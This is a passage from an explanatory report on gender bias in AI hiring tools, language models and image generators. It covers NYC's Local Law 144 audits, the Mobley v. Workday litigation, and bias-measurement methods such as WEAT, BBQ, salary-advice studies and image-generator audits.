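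Many tools may fall outside the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that decides its recruiters merely consult the score doesn't have to publish an audit, and outsiders can't easily check that decision.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. It judged enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).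 The department had particular trouble identifying employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's statement, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

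### A deployed tool at 156 employers

The pymetrics records are the best evidence so far of how one vendor's software treated applicants to many employers. They cover nearly 4.2 million applications between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. For an average position, 58% of applicants were recommended.

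Across all positions, the models recommended 55.1% of women and 55.7% of men. Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position with enough data. They counted adverse impact only where the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap remained significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

| Group | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
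|---|---|---|
| Women | 17 (1.75%) | 0.56% |
| Men | 1 (0.10%) | 0.02% |
| Black applicants | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian applicants | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Black women | 56 (8.48%) | 43.84% |
| Black men | 71 (9.67%) | 35.43% |

Adverse impact on women was therefore rare, though more common than adverse impact on men. If the system had recommended women at the same rate as men for the 17 positions, it would have recommended another 1,218 applications from women. The equivalent figure for Black applicants, compared with the most selected racial group at each position, was 11,513.

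The high figure for Black women mainly reflects race. The study compared them with whichever combination of gender and race had the highest selection rate, and found similar disparities for women and men of the same race. An audit of gender alone would still not have shown that 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on them.

These results don't show that hiring software in general is nearly neutral between women and men. The games didn't use names, career breaks or résumé wording, from which other tools pick up gender. The company also tried to remove adverse impact from its models before using them, which may have worked better for gender than for race. The records end in 2022, before employers began using language models widely.

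The study also shows that one vendor's models can screen out the same applicant for job after job. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendations, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. If a vendor's models shared a bias against women, a rejected woman might gain little by applying to another of its clients.

### What changes when AI does the assessing

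Field experiments can show what would have happened without an AI hiring tool, because researchers decide at random who encounters it. Records of the tool in use don't show this.

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with an AI voice agent, an interview with a human recruiter, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, and applicants interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination about half as often. The drop in reported discrimination is encouraging, but it reflects applicants' perceptions and doesn't establish that equally qualified women and men received equal offers.

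*Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) also found benefits for women in two field experiments on recruitment in technology. In some cases, AI more than doubled women's share of the top applicants. This was partly because women were more willing to apply, as they expected AI to be less prejudiced than a person. AI also changed how human evaluators judged applicants. They scored women below men when they could see names, but the gap closed when they also saw a score from the AI system.

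Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, found the opposite effect on applications. Participants in their online experiment wrote a job application and then decided whether to submit it under each of four arrangements: a human judge, ChatGPT, a human advised by ChatGPT, or ChatGPT advised by a human. Applying could pay more than not applying but was riskier. Compared with a human judge, assessment by ChatGPT alone reduced applications by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 among men. The mixed arrangements also reduced applications, and telling the judge the applicant's gender made no difference.

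Most of the people who withdrew had avoided competition in an earlier task. Women who had avoided competition received the highest average scores from ChatGPT of any group, but they applied least often. An employer could therefore lose some of its strongest female candidates before the software scores anyone.

The two sets of results may differ because women applying for technology jobs may expect prejudice from a human assessor, whereas participants in an online experiment have less reason to. Irlenbusch and colleagues add that the earlier field experiment could not fully separate reactions to AI assessment from reactions to what its use suggested about the employer. In their own study, women and men differed by only 1.4 points, and the stakes were lower than in a real job search.

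An impact ratio can't detect whether AI screening deters women from applying. Suppose 100 women and 100 men would apply to a human recruiter, but once the employer announces AI screening, all the men and only 80 of the women apply. If the tool selects half of each group, its impact ratio is 1.00, although it selects ten fewer women than if all 100 had applied. Auditors should therefore also compare the applicant pool before and after an employer adopts a tool.

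### Who sees the advert

Women can also lose out before they know a job exists. An employer buying an online advert chooses a broad audience, but the platform's software selects which members of that audience see the advert.

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran an advert for careers in science and technology on Facebook in 191 countries and asked the platform to show it to both women and men. Over 20% more men than women saw it, even though women who saw it were more likely to click. The likely cause was the higher price that other advertisers pay to reach young women, because software that maximises views for a fixed budget will then show an advert to men instead. This could happen without any stereotype about who works in science.

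A platform can also create a gap by predicting who will respond. If women have clicked more often on adverts for receptionists and men on adverts for mechanics, software designed to maximise clicks will show each advert mostly to the gender that already dominates the job. In 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta, Facebook's owner, had discriminated by gender in how it showed job adverts. Later that year, France's Defender of Rights also found that the practice was indirect discrimination. Meta disagreed with the French decision, and neither decision is legally binding.

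Employers can check their own adverts by comparing the numbers of women and men who saw each one, which platforms usually report, with the audience they selected. If that audience was half women and 70% of the people who saw the advert were men, the platform's delivery skewed the result. Running an advert for a different job with the same audience and budget helps show whether the job itself made the difference. Audits under New York City's Local Law 144 don't cover this stage, because the city counts people as candidates only after they have applied.

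### The law in December 2026

*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in California, is the main US test of whether a software vendor can be liable for discriminatory screening. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, in 2023 after companies that used the software rejected him more than 100 times. The case originally concerned race, age and disability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in November 2025 he asked to add new plaintiffs and claims of sex discrimination under Title VII and California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. The judge allowed the late additions. In June 2026, she refused to dismiss the California claims because Workday allegedly runs its screening tools from its headquarters in the state.

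Both sets of sex-discrimination claims are therefore still open, but only as disparate-impact claims. The judge rejected the argument that Workday intended to discriminate, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). She accepted that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of its customers if they delegated advancing and rejecting candidates to its software, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains.

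The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent nationwide classes of applicants, including women. Workday opposed this in November, arguing that employers make the decisions and that each one configures the tools differently. It also asked the court to break up a separate group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. A hearing on both requests is scheduled for 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools disadvantage women.

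Workday's filings also show why records matter. The company says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday handed over contained no ages. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. But accounts from rejected applicants can't settle the matter, because calculating selection rates also requires knowing who succeeded.

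Federal agencies are unlikely to bring such cases. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The Justice Department went further in 2026 with an opinion against the EEOC's guidelines, leaving enforcement largely to private lawsuits and the states.

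Several states have added rules of their own:

- Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions since 1 January 2026 and requires employers to give notice when they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).
- Connecticut has barred employers since 1 October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.
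- California's regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep relevant records for four years. Courts may also consider whether an employer tested its tool for bias.

The EU's AI Act classes software for targeting job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk. Developers will have to examine their training data for possible bias and make sure people can oversee the systems, and employers will have to tell applicants when they use such a system. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools. The Act has banned software that infers people's emotions at work since February 2025, except for medical and safety purposes. Older bans on direct and indirect sex discrimination already cover decisions employers make with AI.

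## Measuring gender bias in language models

Language models can stereotype women and men or give them different advice, even when they aren't used to screen job applicants. Researchers test for this bias by measuring which words a model associates with each gender, asking it questions with set answers, analysing the text it writes, and checking whether its replies change with the user's gender. These methods can produce opposite results for the same model.

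### Associations between words

The Word Embedding Association Test adapts psychology's Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing keys. They tend to be faster when a pairing matches an association they already hold, such as women's names with words about family. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) replaced reaction times with the similarity between embeddings. *Science* published a later version of the paper in 2017.

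The test measures similarity as the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For a word w and two sets of attribute words, A and B, the association score is

s(w, A, B) = average cos(w, a) over A − average cos(w, b) over B

The test then compares two sets of target words, X and Y:

effect size = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the target words

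In this invented example, the targets are two men's names and two women's names. Set A contains "salary" and "office", and set B contains "home" and "wedding".

| Name | Average similarity to A | Average similarity to B | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.32 | 0.18 | +0.14 |
| Paul | 0.28 | 0.18 | +0.10 |
| Amy | 0.22 | 0.32 | −0.10 |
| Lisa | 0.24 | 0.30 | −0.06 |

The men's names average +0.12 and the women's −0.08, a difference of 0.20. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the four scores, 0.102, gives an effect size of 1.96, close to the maximum of 2.

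To check whether chance could explain the result, the test regroups the names in every possible way and counts how often the gap is at least as large. Four names can be split into two labelled pairs in only six ways, so even this near-maximum effect would arise by chance one time in six. With eight names per gender, there are 12,870 ways, so the test can detect much smaller effects.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues measured associations in word embeddings trained on 840 billion words of web text, using eight names per gender. The effect size was 1.81 for associating men's names with career and women's names with family, and 1.24 for associating male words with science and female words with the arts. These effect sizes can't be compared with the results of human tests, because the subjects are words rather than people.

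One study of word embeddings found that an occupation's association with female words closely tracked women's share of its US workforce (correlation 0.90 across 50 occupations). The embeddings had therefore picked up accurate information about who does which job. That information would help estimate the gender make-up of an occupation but would be harmful in a tool that ranks applicants for an engineering job.

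*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticises studies of bias in word embeddings for using short word lists and often omitting neutral words as a control. Without a control, a researcher can't tell whether "wedding" is unusually close to women's names or whether many unrelated words are just as close.

The original test also assumes that each word has one fixed embedding. In newer models, a word's representation changes with the words around it, so *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) put the words into short template sentences such as "T is interested in A", where T is a gendered word and A an attribute. Users of commercial chatbots usually can't see the embeddings.

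Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, devised a version that needs only a prompt. They gave a chatbot a list of words and told it to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. The score is

bias = share of Julia's words that fit the female stereotype + share of Ben's words that fit the male stereotype − 1

The bias score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association. In one typical reply, OpenAI's GPT-4 sorted 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". It assigned five humanities subjects and two sciences to "girl", and the reverse to "boy", for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. All eight models in the study linked boys with science.

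The instruction forces the model to choose, so a model that has learned the stereotype but wouldn't otherwise apply it may still reproduce it. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that a score of zero isn't necessarily desirable, because it may mean the model can't recognise stereotypes. Mehner, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *A database to support the evaluation of gender biases in GPT-4o output*, let the model assign each word to one gender or to both. They also included words for non-binary people, whom most association tests leave out.

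To see whether associations affect decisions, Bai and colleagues had each model write short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then decide who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. Most of the models tended to give Ben the management workshop. The bias was weaker when GPT-4 considered one person at a time. It agreed 91% of the time that a female student should study science and 100% of the time that she should study humanities. In résumé audits, models also showed stronger preferences when they compared candidates.

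### Questions with set answers

A benchmark of set questions is easier to score, because its designers decide in advance which answers are correct. WinoBias, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2018, tests whether software can work out whom a pronoun refers to. Here is an invented item of the same kind:

- The mechanic phoned the receptionist because he needed the customer's address.
- The mechanic phoned the receptionist because she needed the customer's address.

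In both sentences, the person who needed the address is the mechanic. A system that relies on stereotypes will get the first right but may link "she" in the second to the receptionist. The bias score is the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that go against it. A system that is right on 95% of the first group and 80% of the second has a bias score of 15 percentage points.

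The benchmark measures whether a stereotype overrides the meaning of a sentence, so using it doesn't require deciding what share of mechanics should be women. But it covers only a narrow task. It has also been public since 2018, so newer models may have been trained on its sentences and could score well because they memorized them.

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) tests whether a model relies on a stereotype when it lacks the information to answer a question. A gender question in this style might be: "Laura and Daniel both sat the maths exam. Who found it difficult?" The correct answer is "unknown". A second version adds that Laura finished early with full marks while Daniel ran out of time, so the answer becomes Daniel. This version is needed because a model that answered "unknown" to everything would get all the ambiguous questions right.

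Accuracy alone doesn't reveal which way the mistakes lean. For ambiguous questions, BBQ's creators defined the bias score as

bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / all answers other than "unknown" − 1)

Suppose a model correctly answers "unknown" to 980 of 1,000 ambiguous questions, and 16 of its 20 mistakes match a stereotype. Its score is 0.02 × (2 × 16/20 − 1) = 0.012, which is close to zero even though most of its mistakes match a stereotype. A score near zero can therefore mean that mistakes are rare, that they match and contradict stereotypes about equally often, or both.

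AI companies still use BBQ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports accuracy on both kinds of question and a bias score under bias and integrity. The benchmark also covers age, race, disability and other characteristics, so an overall figure can hide a problem specific to gender.

GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" on 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions when Bai and colleagues tested it, yet the same model sorted school subjects by gender and assigned a management workshop to a man named Ben. A high score shows that a model can decline to guess when "unknown" is an option, but not what it will do when it has to write a story about a surgeon or give advice about a salary. A model can also score well by ignoring gender where it matters, as Wang and colleagues found with factual questions about groups.

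### Letters, job suggestions, stories and translations

Tests of free text are closer to how people use chatbots, but researchers have to turn the writing into numbers. These tests often use reference letters. The researcher gives a model two biographies that differ only in name and pronouns, requests a letter for each, and compares how the letters describe the person. Scientific American's *ChatGPT Replicates Gender Bias in Recommendation Letters* reports on a study that tested ChatGPT and Stanford University's Alpaca model in this way. According to *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026), the letters portrayed men more in terms of achievement and initiative, and women more in terms of warmth and cooperation.

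Psychologists call the first kind of language agentic and the second communal. "She led the project" is agentic, while "she supported her colleagues" is communal. Hossain and colleagues used a trained classifier to label each sentence and defined

agency gap = average share of agentic sentences about men − average share about women

If 6 of 10 sentences in a man's letter are agentic and 4 of 10 are in a woman's, the gap is 0.2. The classifier was right about 92% of the time on its test set. Its mistakes could create a false gap if it labels the same sentence differently when the pronoun changes. A researcher can check this by swapping the pronouns in finished letters and scoring them again.

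Hossain and colleagues also measured how often a suggested career matched the person's gender. They counted an occupation as stereotypically female if women hold more than 60% of its US jobs, and as stereotypically male if men do. They then had Meta's Llama 3.3 write 1,600 career plans, half with neutral instructions and half with instructions to follow stereotypes.

| Instructions | Agentic share, men | Agentic share, women | Careers that matched the stereotype |
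|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.610 | 0.591 | 35% |
| Biased | 0.631 | 0.288 | 74% |

The combined figure of 35% in the last column masks the model's tendency to suggest male-dominated careers. Under neutral instructions, it suggested them to 67.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women. These suggestions counted as matches for men but not for women, which kept the combined figure low. Whether this pattern is fair depends on the standard, because the model treats women and men alike but steers both away from occupations where women are the majority. Evaluators should publish the results for each gender alongside any combined rate.

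People who write with a biased assistant may adopt its bias. In the second part of the experiment, 123 students wrote career plans from similar biographies. The agency gap was 0.24 with the biased assistant, 0.12 without AI and 0.03 with the neutral assistant. As in the model's own essays, the biased assistant mainly reduced agentic language about women. The researchers had deliberately made it biased, so the result shows that bias can pass from a model to a writer, but does not show how much passes from ordinary products. Each group wrote only about 20 essays about each gender, so the apparent benefit of the neutral assistant over no AI needs a larger test.

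A language model can suggest similar jobs for women and men but describe them differently. *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on profiles of 12 women and 12 men, all Italian graduates under 35, running each profile three times. The model had to suggest a job, an industry and three adjectives for the candidate. Neither the jobs (p = 0.27) nor the industries (p = 0.38) differed significantly by gender, but the adjectives did (p = 0.002). GPT-5 gave women 27 adjectives in the relational and emotional group, such as "empathetic", and gave men 11. It gave men 25 adjectives in the leadership group, such as "influential", and gave women 13.

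These results are weaker than the p-values suggest. With only 36 runs per gender, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in jobs. It also treated the three adjectives in each answer and the repeated runs of each profile as independent, although they are probably related. Still, the pattern in the adjectives matches what researchers found in reference letters.

A researcher can measure gender bias in stories by asking a model for many short stories about "a plumber" or "a nurse", without specifying gender, and counting the main characters who are women, men or neither. The researcher then compares each group's share with a chosen target.

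Translation provides a clearer test if some of the sentences have a right answer. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" doesn't specify the doctor's gender, so an English translation has to add a gender, use "they" or offer alternatives. A tester can translate the same sentence with 50 occupations and count each choice. The tester can then add a sentence before it that makes the gender clear, such as one saying that the speaker's sister works at a hospital. "He is a doctor" is then a mistake, whatever one thinks about the right share of female doctors. Comparing error rates for sisters and brothers, in male-dominated and female-dominated occupations, separates translation errors from the model's choice of gender when the source leaves it open. Like BBQ, this test pairs ambiguous cases with clear ones, but the model has to produce the answer itself.

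### Whether the user's gender changes the answer

These tests all concern the people a model writes about, but a chatbot might also treat its users differently, for example because it remembers their names. In a 2024 study, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI changed users' names while keeping their requests the same, then used a language model to look for patterns in the replies. OpenAI reported no difference in overall quality between groups. Where names did change a reply, fewer than 1% of the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. The study's use of real requests is a major strength, but OpenAI has since replaced the models it covered.

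An average over all requests can hide a large effect on a few important ones. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, studied advice for people preparing to negotiate a job offer. In their first study, they sent 6,000 open-ended requests for advice, modelled on those of professionals who had used an AI negotiation coach. The fictional candidates were managers or consultants aged 35 or 45, and each stated their gender. On average, the recommended salary was $2,408 higher for men than for otherwise identical women.

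The second study sent 80,000 requests to four models, conveyed gender through names and pronouns, and asked for a target salary and a ranking of 25 terms to negotiate. All four models recommended higher salaries for men, by $5,820 on average. Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest gap, at $1,594, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, at $15,915. Each model received the same number of requests, so the average without Claude would be about $2,500. Born and colleagues therefore put more weight on the gap's consistent direction than on its average size. The finding also fits a 2025 study of five models described in The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025).

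The advice also differed on what to negotiate for. In the first study, 80% of mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 61% of mentions of stock options were in advice to men. In the second, the models gave higher priority to remote work and parental leave for women, and to company shares and help with relocation for men. Separately, 500 US adults rated how strongly each term suited a traditional breadwinner or caregiver. The more a term suggested caregiving, the less the models prioritised it for men (correlation −0.71).

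Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to someone who has said nothing about their own preferences is statistical discrimination, even if the model accurately predicts what women and men tend to want. Preferences also depend on circumstances. The paper cites research in which differences between women and men in demand for family-friendly terms shrank once the long-term loss of pay was made clear. Average preferences can't easily justify the salary gap either, because a preference for flexible hours doesn't explain why a woman should open a salary negotiation with a lower figure than a man with the same qualifications. A chatbot can avoid most of the problem by asking what the user wants.

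Three of these models, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, had not significantly favoured men in Gao and colleagues' résumé test. An employer or user can therefore infer little about how a model will behave on one task from a clean result on another. Neither of the salary studies followed real people, so nobody yet knows how many women would accept the lower figure or earn less because of it.

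A user's writing style can matter even if the model is never given the user's name. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two ways. One version added features that linguists have found more often in women's writing: hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", words such as "we" and "our", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other removed hedges and tag questions, and used "I" and neutral adjectives. They then compared four models' replies.

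The requests with features associated with women generally led to simpler and less formal text, with shorter words and a lower reading grade. The effect was clearest in emails and job applications. The politeness of the generated text didn't differ significantly, although the requests differed greatly in politeness. Adding an instruction to sign off with a woman's or a man's name had virtually no effect, so a test that only swaps names would have missed the difference, just as a paired-résumé test misses a rule about career breaks. Anyone who writes in this style could receive the simpler text, whatever their gender.

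One possible explanation is that the models merely mirror the request's style. Van Koevering and Field found that the complexity of a request explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of replies. This is weaker evidence against mirroring than it seems, because much of the variation comes from differences between tasks, not from the gap between the two versions of a request. In a more relevant check, they tested whether copying hedges and similar features from the request caused the gap, and found that it explained only part of the gap, and only for a few of the measures.

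The measures may also reflect something other than the quality of the email. In the researchers' example, the request beginning "Let's compose an email together" got a reply that opened with a friendly offer to help, while the direct request got only the email. Such an opening makes a reply less formal even if the email is just as good. Plain language can also be an advantage at work. *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026) reports that an AI judge usually found the replies to man-associated requests more authoritative and competent, but nobody has tested whether colleagues or managers agree.

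The rewritten requests were also more extreme than typical ones because they combined several features that are individually uncommon. In the collection the researchers drew their requests from, hedges appeared in about 5% of full-sentence requests and tag questions in under 1%. Human raters found the rewrites slightly less realistic than real requests (3.8 versus 4.4 out of 5). The study is good evidence that style affects the reply, but not of how much replies to actual women and men differ.

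### How far to trust the tests

Some benchmark items don't measure a stereotype. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues examined four sets of paired sentences, including WinoBias, and found faults such as unclear stereotypes, ungrammatical sentences and pairs that differed in more than the group they mentioned. Suppose an item contrasts "Women are bad at maths" with "Men are bad at cooking". A model may prefer one sentence because of the subject, the wording or the gender, and we can't tell which from the score. Adding thousands of such items makes the average score more precise but doesn't make it any clearer what the score measures.

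Even well-made test items may not predict how a model behaves in use. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2021) compared association scores for embeddings with the bias of systems built on them and found no reliable relationship. Editing embeddings therefore has limited value as a remedy, because it could lower the association score and leave the finished system just as biased.

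Bai and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result with their prompt-based test. For each one-point increase in GPT-4's association score, on a scale from −1 to 1, the odds of a biased decision were about 2.7 times as high. But they collected the associations and the decision in a single prompt, so a model that has just paired Julia with weddings may give her the wedding workshop because of that earlier answer. The figure also combines results for gender, race, religion and health. Bai and colleagues recommend the association score as a first indicator of where to look for discrimination, which is a reasonable use.

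Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, compared short, artificial "trick tests" with tasks closer to real use, such as writing bedtime stories and exercises for people learning English. The model that looked least biased on the trick tests was not reliably the least biased on the realistic tasks. They concluded that evaluators should base tests on realistic uses and on effects that matter to people. The salary studies come close to meeting this standard, since a user might well ask the same question and the answer is in dollars.

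Realistic tests cost more than benchmarks such as BBQ, cover fewer situations and leave more to the evaluator's judgement. A developer can run BBQ the same way on every new version of a model and notice a sudden change, which is harder with reference letters. Realism also doesn't settle what the result should be. Mehner and colleagues argue that people who build such tests should state the values behind them, because no set of prompts is neutral. Their own framework, feminist standpoint theory, gives priority to the perspectives of marginalised groups. A reader who prefers formal equality would want a different test, but can see from the stated values where they disagree.

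### What a sound test suite would contain

Suppose a company wants to offer a chatbot that gives career advice and drafts applications. Its evaluators could start with real requests from users who have agreed to this, group them by task, and write down a standard for each. For salary advice, the standard might be that equally qualified women and men receive the same figure. For a story with no specified gender, it would be a target share. The suite would then need:

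- **Several cues to gender.** Evaluators should vary stated gender, names, pronouns and writing style separately, because the Johns Hopkins experiment found an effect of style where names had almost none. Some tests should include non-binary users and "they".
- **Outcomes that users care about.** These include the recommended salary, the jobs suggested and whether a translation is correct. For reference letters, evaluators can add measures of agentic language, and ask people who don't know the purpose of the test which candidate they would interview.
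- **Controls.** As in a paired-résumé test, swapping one woman's name for another and repeating the same request shows how much replies vary for reasons unrelated to gender.
- **Separate results.** Evaluators should report women's and men's results for each task, occupation and model, since averages can hide opposite biases.
- **Checked and unpublished items.** People should review every item for the faults that Blodgett and colleagues catalogued in 2021. Keeping some items private prevents a model from learning the answers in training.
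- **A few standard benchmarks.** BBQ and WinoBias can reveal when an update has made a model worse, but a good score on them shouldn't count as proof that the chatbot is fair.

The suite also has to be large enough to detect a gap. For a numerical result such as a salary, a common rule of thumb is that an 80% chance of detection requires about 16 / d² independent replies per group, where d is the gap divided by the standard deviation. In the second salary study, d ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 across the four models. Detecting the largest gap would take about 50 replies per gender, and the smallest about 800. With 36 replies per gender, as in the GPT-5 study, a test would detect the largest gap about two-thirds of the time and the smallest less than a tenth of the time.

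## Measuring gender bias in image generators

To audit an image generator, a researcher requests many pictures with prompts that don't mention gender, counts the women and men in them, and compares the share of women with a target. The result depends heavily on the wording of the prompts, the labelling of each person and the choice of target. Even an accurate count can miss bias in how the pictures portray women and men.

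### The procedure, with 100 pictures of an engineer

The auditor starts by writing several neutral prompts for each job. A bare prompt such as "a surgeon" can produce a group of people, so *Beyond the Prompt* (Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues, 2025) used "a portrait of a surgeon" instead. The auditor should record the model's version, its settings and the date. Commercial services may add hidden instructions to a prompt and change them without notice, so the results apply to the product on that date, not to the underlying model.

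Next, the auditor labels the perceived gender of the person in each picture as woman, man or unclear. Suppose 12 of 100 pictures of an engineer show women. Another 100 pictures from the same prompt would probably contain a slightly different number, so the auditor needs a range for the generator's underlying share. The Wilson interval is a common choice because it still works when a share is close to 0% or 100%:

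(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of women in the sample (0.12), n is the number of pictures (100), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 7% to 20%. If women hold 38% of engineering jobs in the country concerned, the generator shows too few women whether the target is the workforce share or an even split. But *Newer Is Not Fairer* gives a US figure of only 16%. That is inside the interval, so the same sample would be no evidence that the generator departs from the US workforce share.

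For other jobs, the same pictures can meet one target and miss the other. Suppose 88 of 100 pictures of a nurse show women, which gives an interval of about 80% to 93%. Women are 87% of registered nurses in the United States, so the generator matches the workforce but is far from an even split.

Small samples can detect only large gaps. If the true share is half, a sample of 20 pictures will typically fall within 22 percentage points of it, a sample of 100 within 10 points, and a sample of 1,000 within 3. Pooling several prompts makes the estimate look more precise than it is, because pictures from the same prompt tend to resemble each other. The auditor should therefore report the result for each prompt as well as the total. An audit of a video generator can follow the same steps but should count clips rather than frames, since every frame of a clip may show the same person.

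### Jobs and everyday scenes

Bianchi's team and Luccioni's team published influential audits of image generators in 2023. According to *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Luccioni's team tested Stable Diffusion and other models on 150 occupations and found that men and white people dominated the pictures.

Gender balance did not steadily improve in later versions of Stable Diffusion. *Newer Is Not Fairer* tested four versions on 20 jobs, with 100 pictures of each job from each version. Men appeared in 77% of the pictures from each of the two oldest versions, 81% from the third (SDXL) and 70% from the newest (SD 3 Medium). All four versions showed men in 96% or 97% of engineer pictures. They showed women in 1% to 18% of scientist pictures, although women hold 48% of US jobs in that category.

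These models seem to have had a general bias towards showing men, as well as linking particular jobs with one gender. Exaggerated job stereotypes alone would have produced too many women in jobs associated with women, but 58% of the pictures across ten such jobs showed men. One version showed women in 22% of its pictures of social workers, although women make up 82% of social workers in the US.

*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) extended the method beyond jobs, using 3,217 prompts that covered 1,405 everyday activities, 737 places, 500 objects and 575 occupations. Five open models each made 200 pictures per prompt, 40 for each of five openings such as "a person" and "a colleague". The researchers removed pictures that showed no identifiable woman or man, or showed both, which left about 2.3 million.

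Women made up 88% of the people caring for babies and 68% of those doing laundry, but only 3% of those mowing lawns and 8% of those maintaining cars. They appeared in 34% of pictures of ordinary work activities and 24% of pictures about making or managing money. The pictures follow traditional roles, but most of these scenes have no official statistics to check whether the pictures exaggerate those roles. Removing mixed groups may have affected the results for social activities, where women and men often appear together.

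Girrbach and colleagues could compare the pictures with the US workforce for 365 occupations. Depending on the model, the pictures overrepresented men in 79% to 88% of the occupations where most workers are men, but overrepresented women in only 41% to 63% of those where most workers are women. Larger models were not noticeably less biased than smaller ones.

Hospital jobs produced some of the most extreme results. Vandewiele and colleagues tested six open models on five jobs, with five wordings per job, and generated 100 pictures for each combination of model, job and wording. All 3,000 pictures of nurses showed women. If the models had matched the US workforce, about 390 would have shown men. Five of the models showed men in 92% to 100% of their surgeon pictures. The sixth, FLUX.1-dev, showed men in only 23%, and also showed mostly women as paramedics and hospital directors.

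For *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) generated 21,140 pictures with five models, using prompts in several languages, and compared them with German employment statistics. They also built a platform where people judged the pictures for bias. The usual metrics agreed only partly with these judgements, so a good score does not guarantee that users will find the pictures fair.

### Small changes in wording

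Prompts that seem interchangeable can produce opposite results. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) made 3,200 pictures in January 2026 with two commercial generators, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, using prompts that didn't mention a job. OpenAI's generator showed men in 99% of pictures for "a human being" but in 27.5% for "someone". Google's generator showed women in 86.5% to 99.5% of pictures, depending on the wording. An auditor who tried only "someone" would have concluded that both products favour women.

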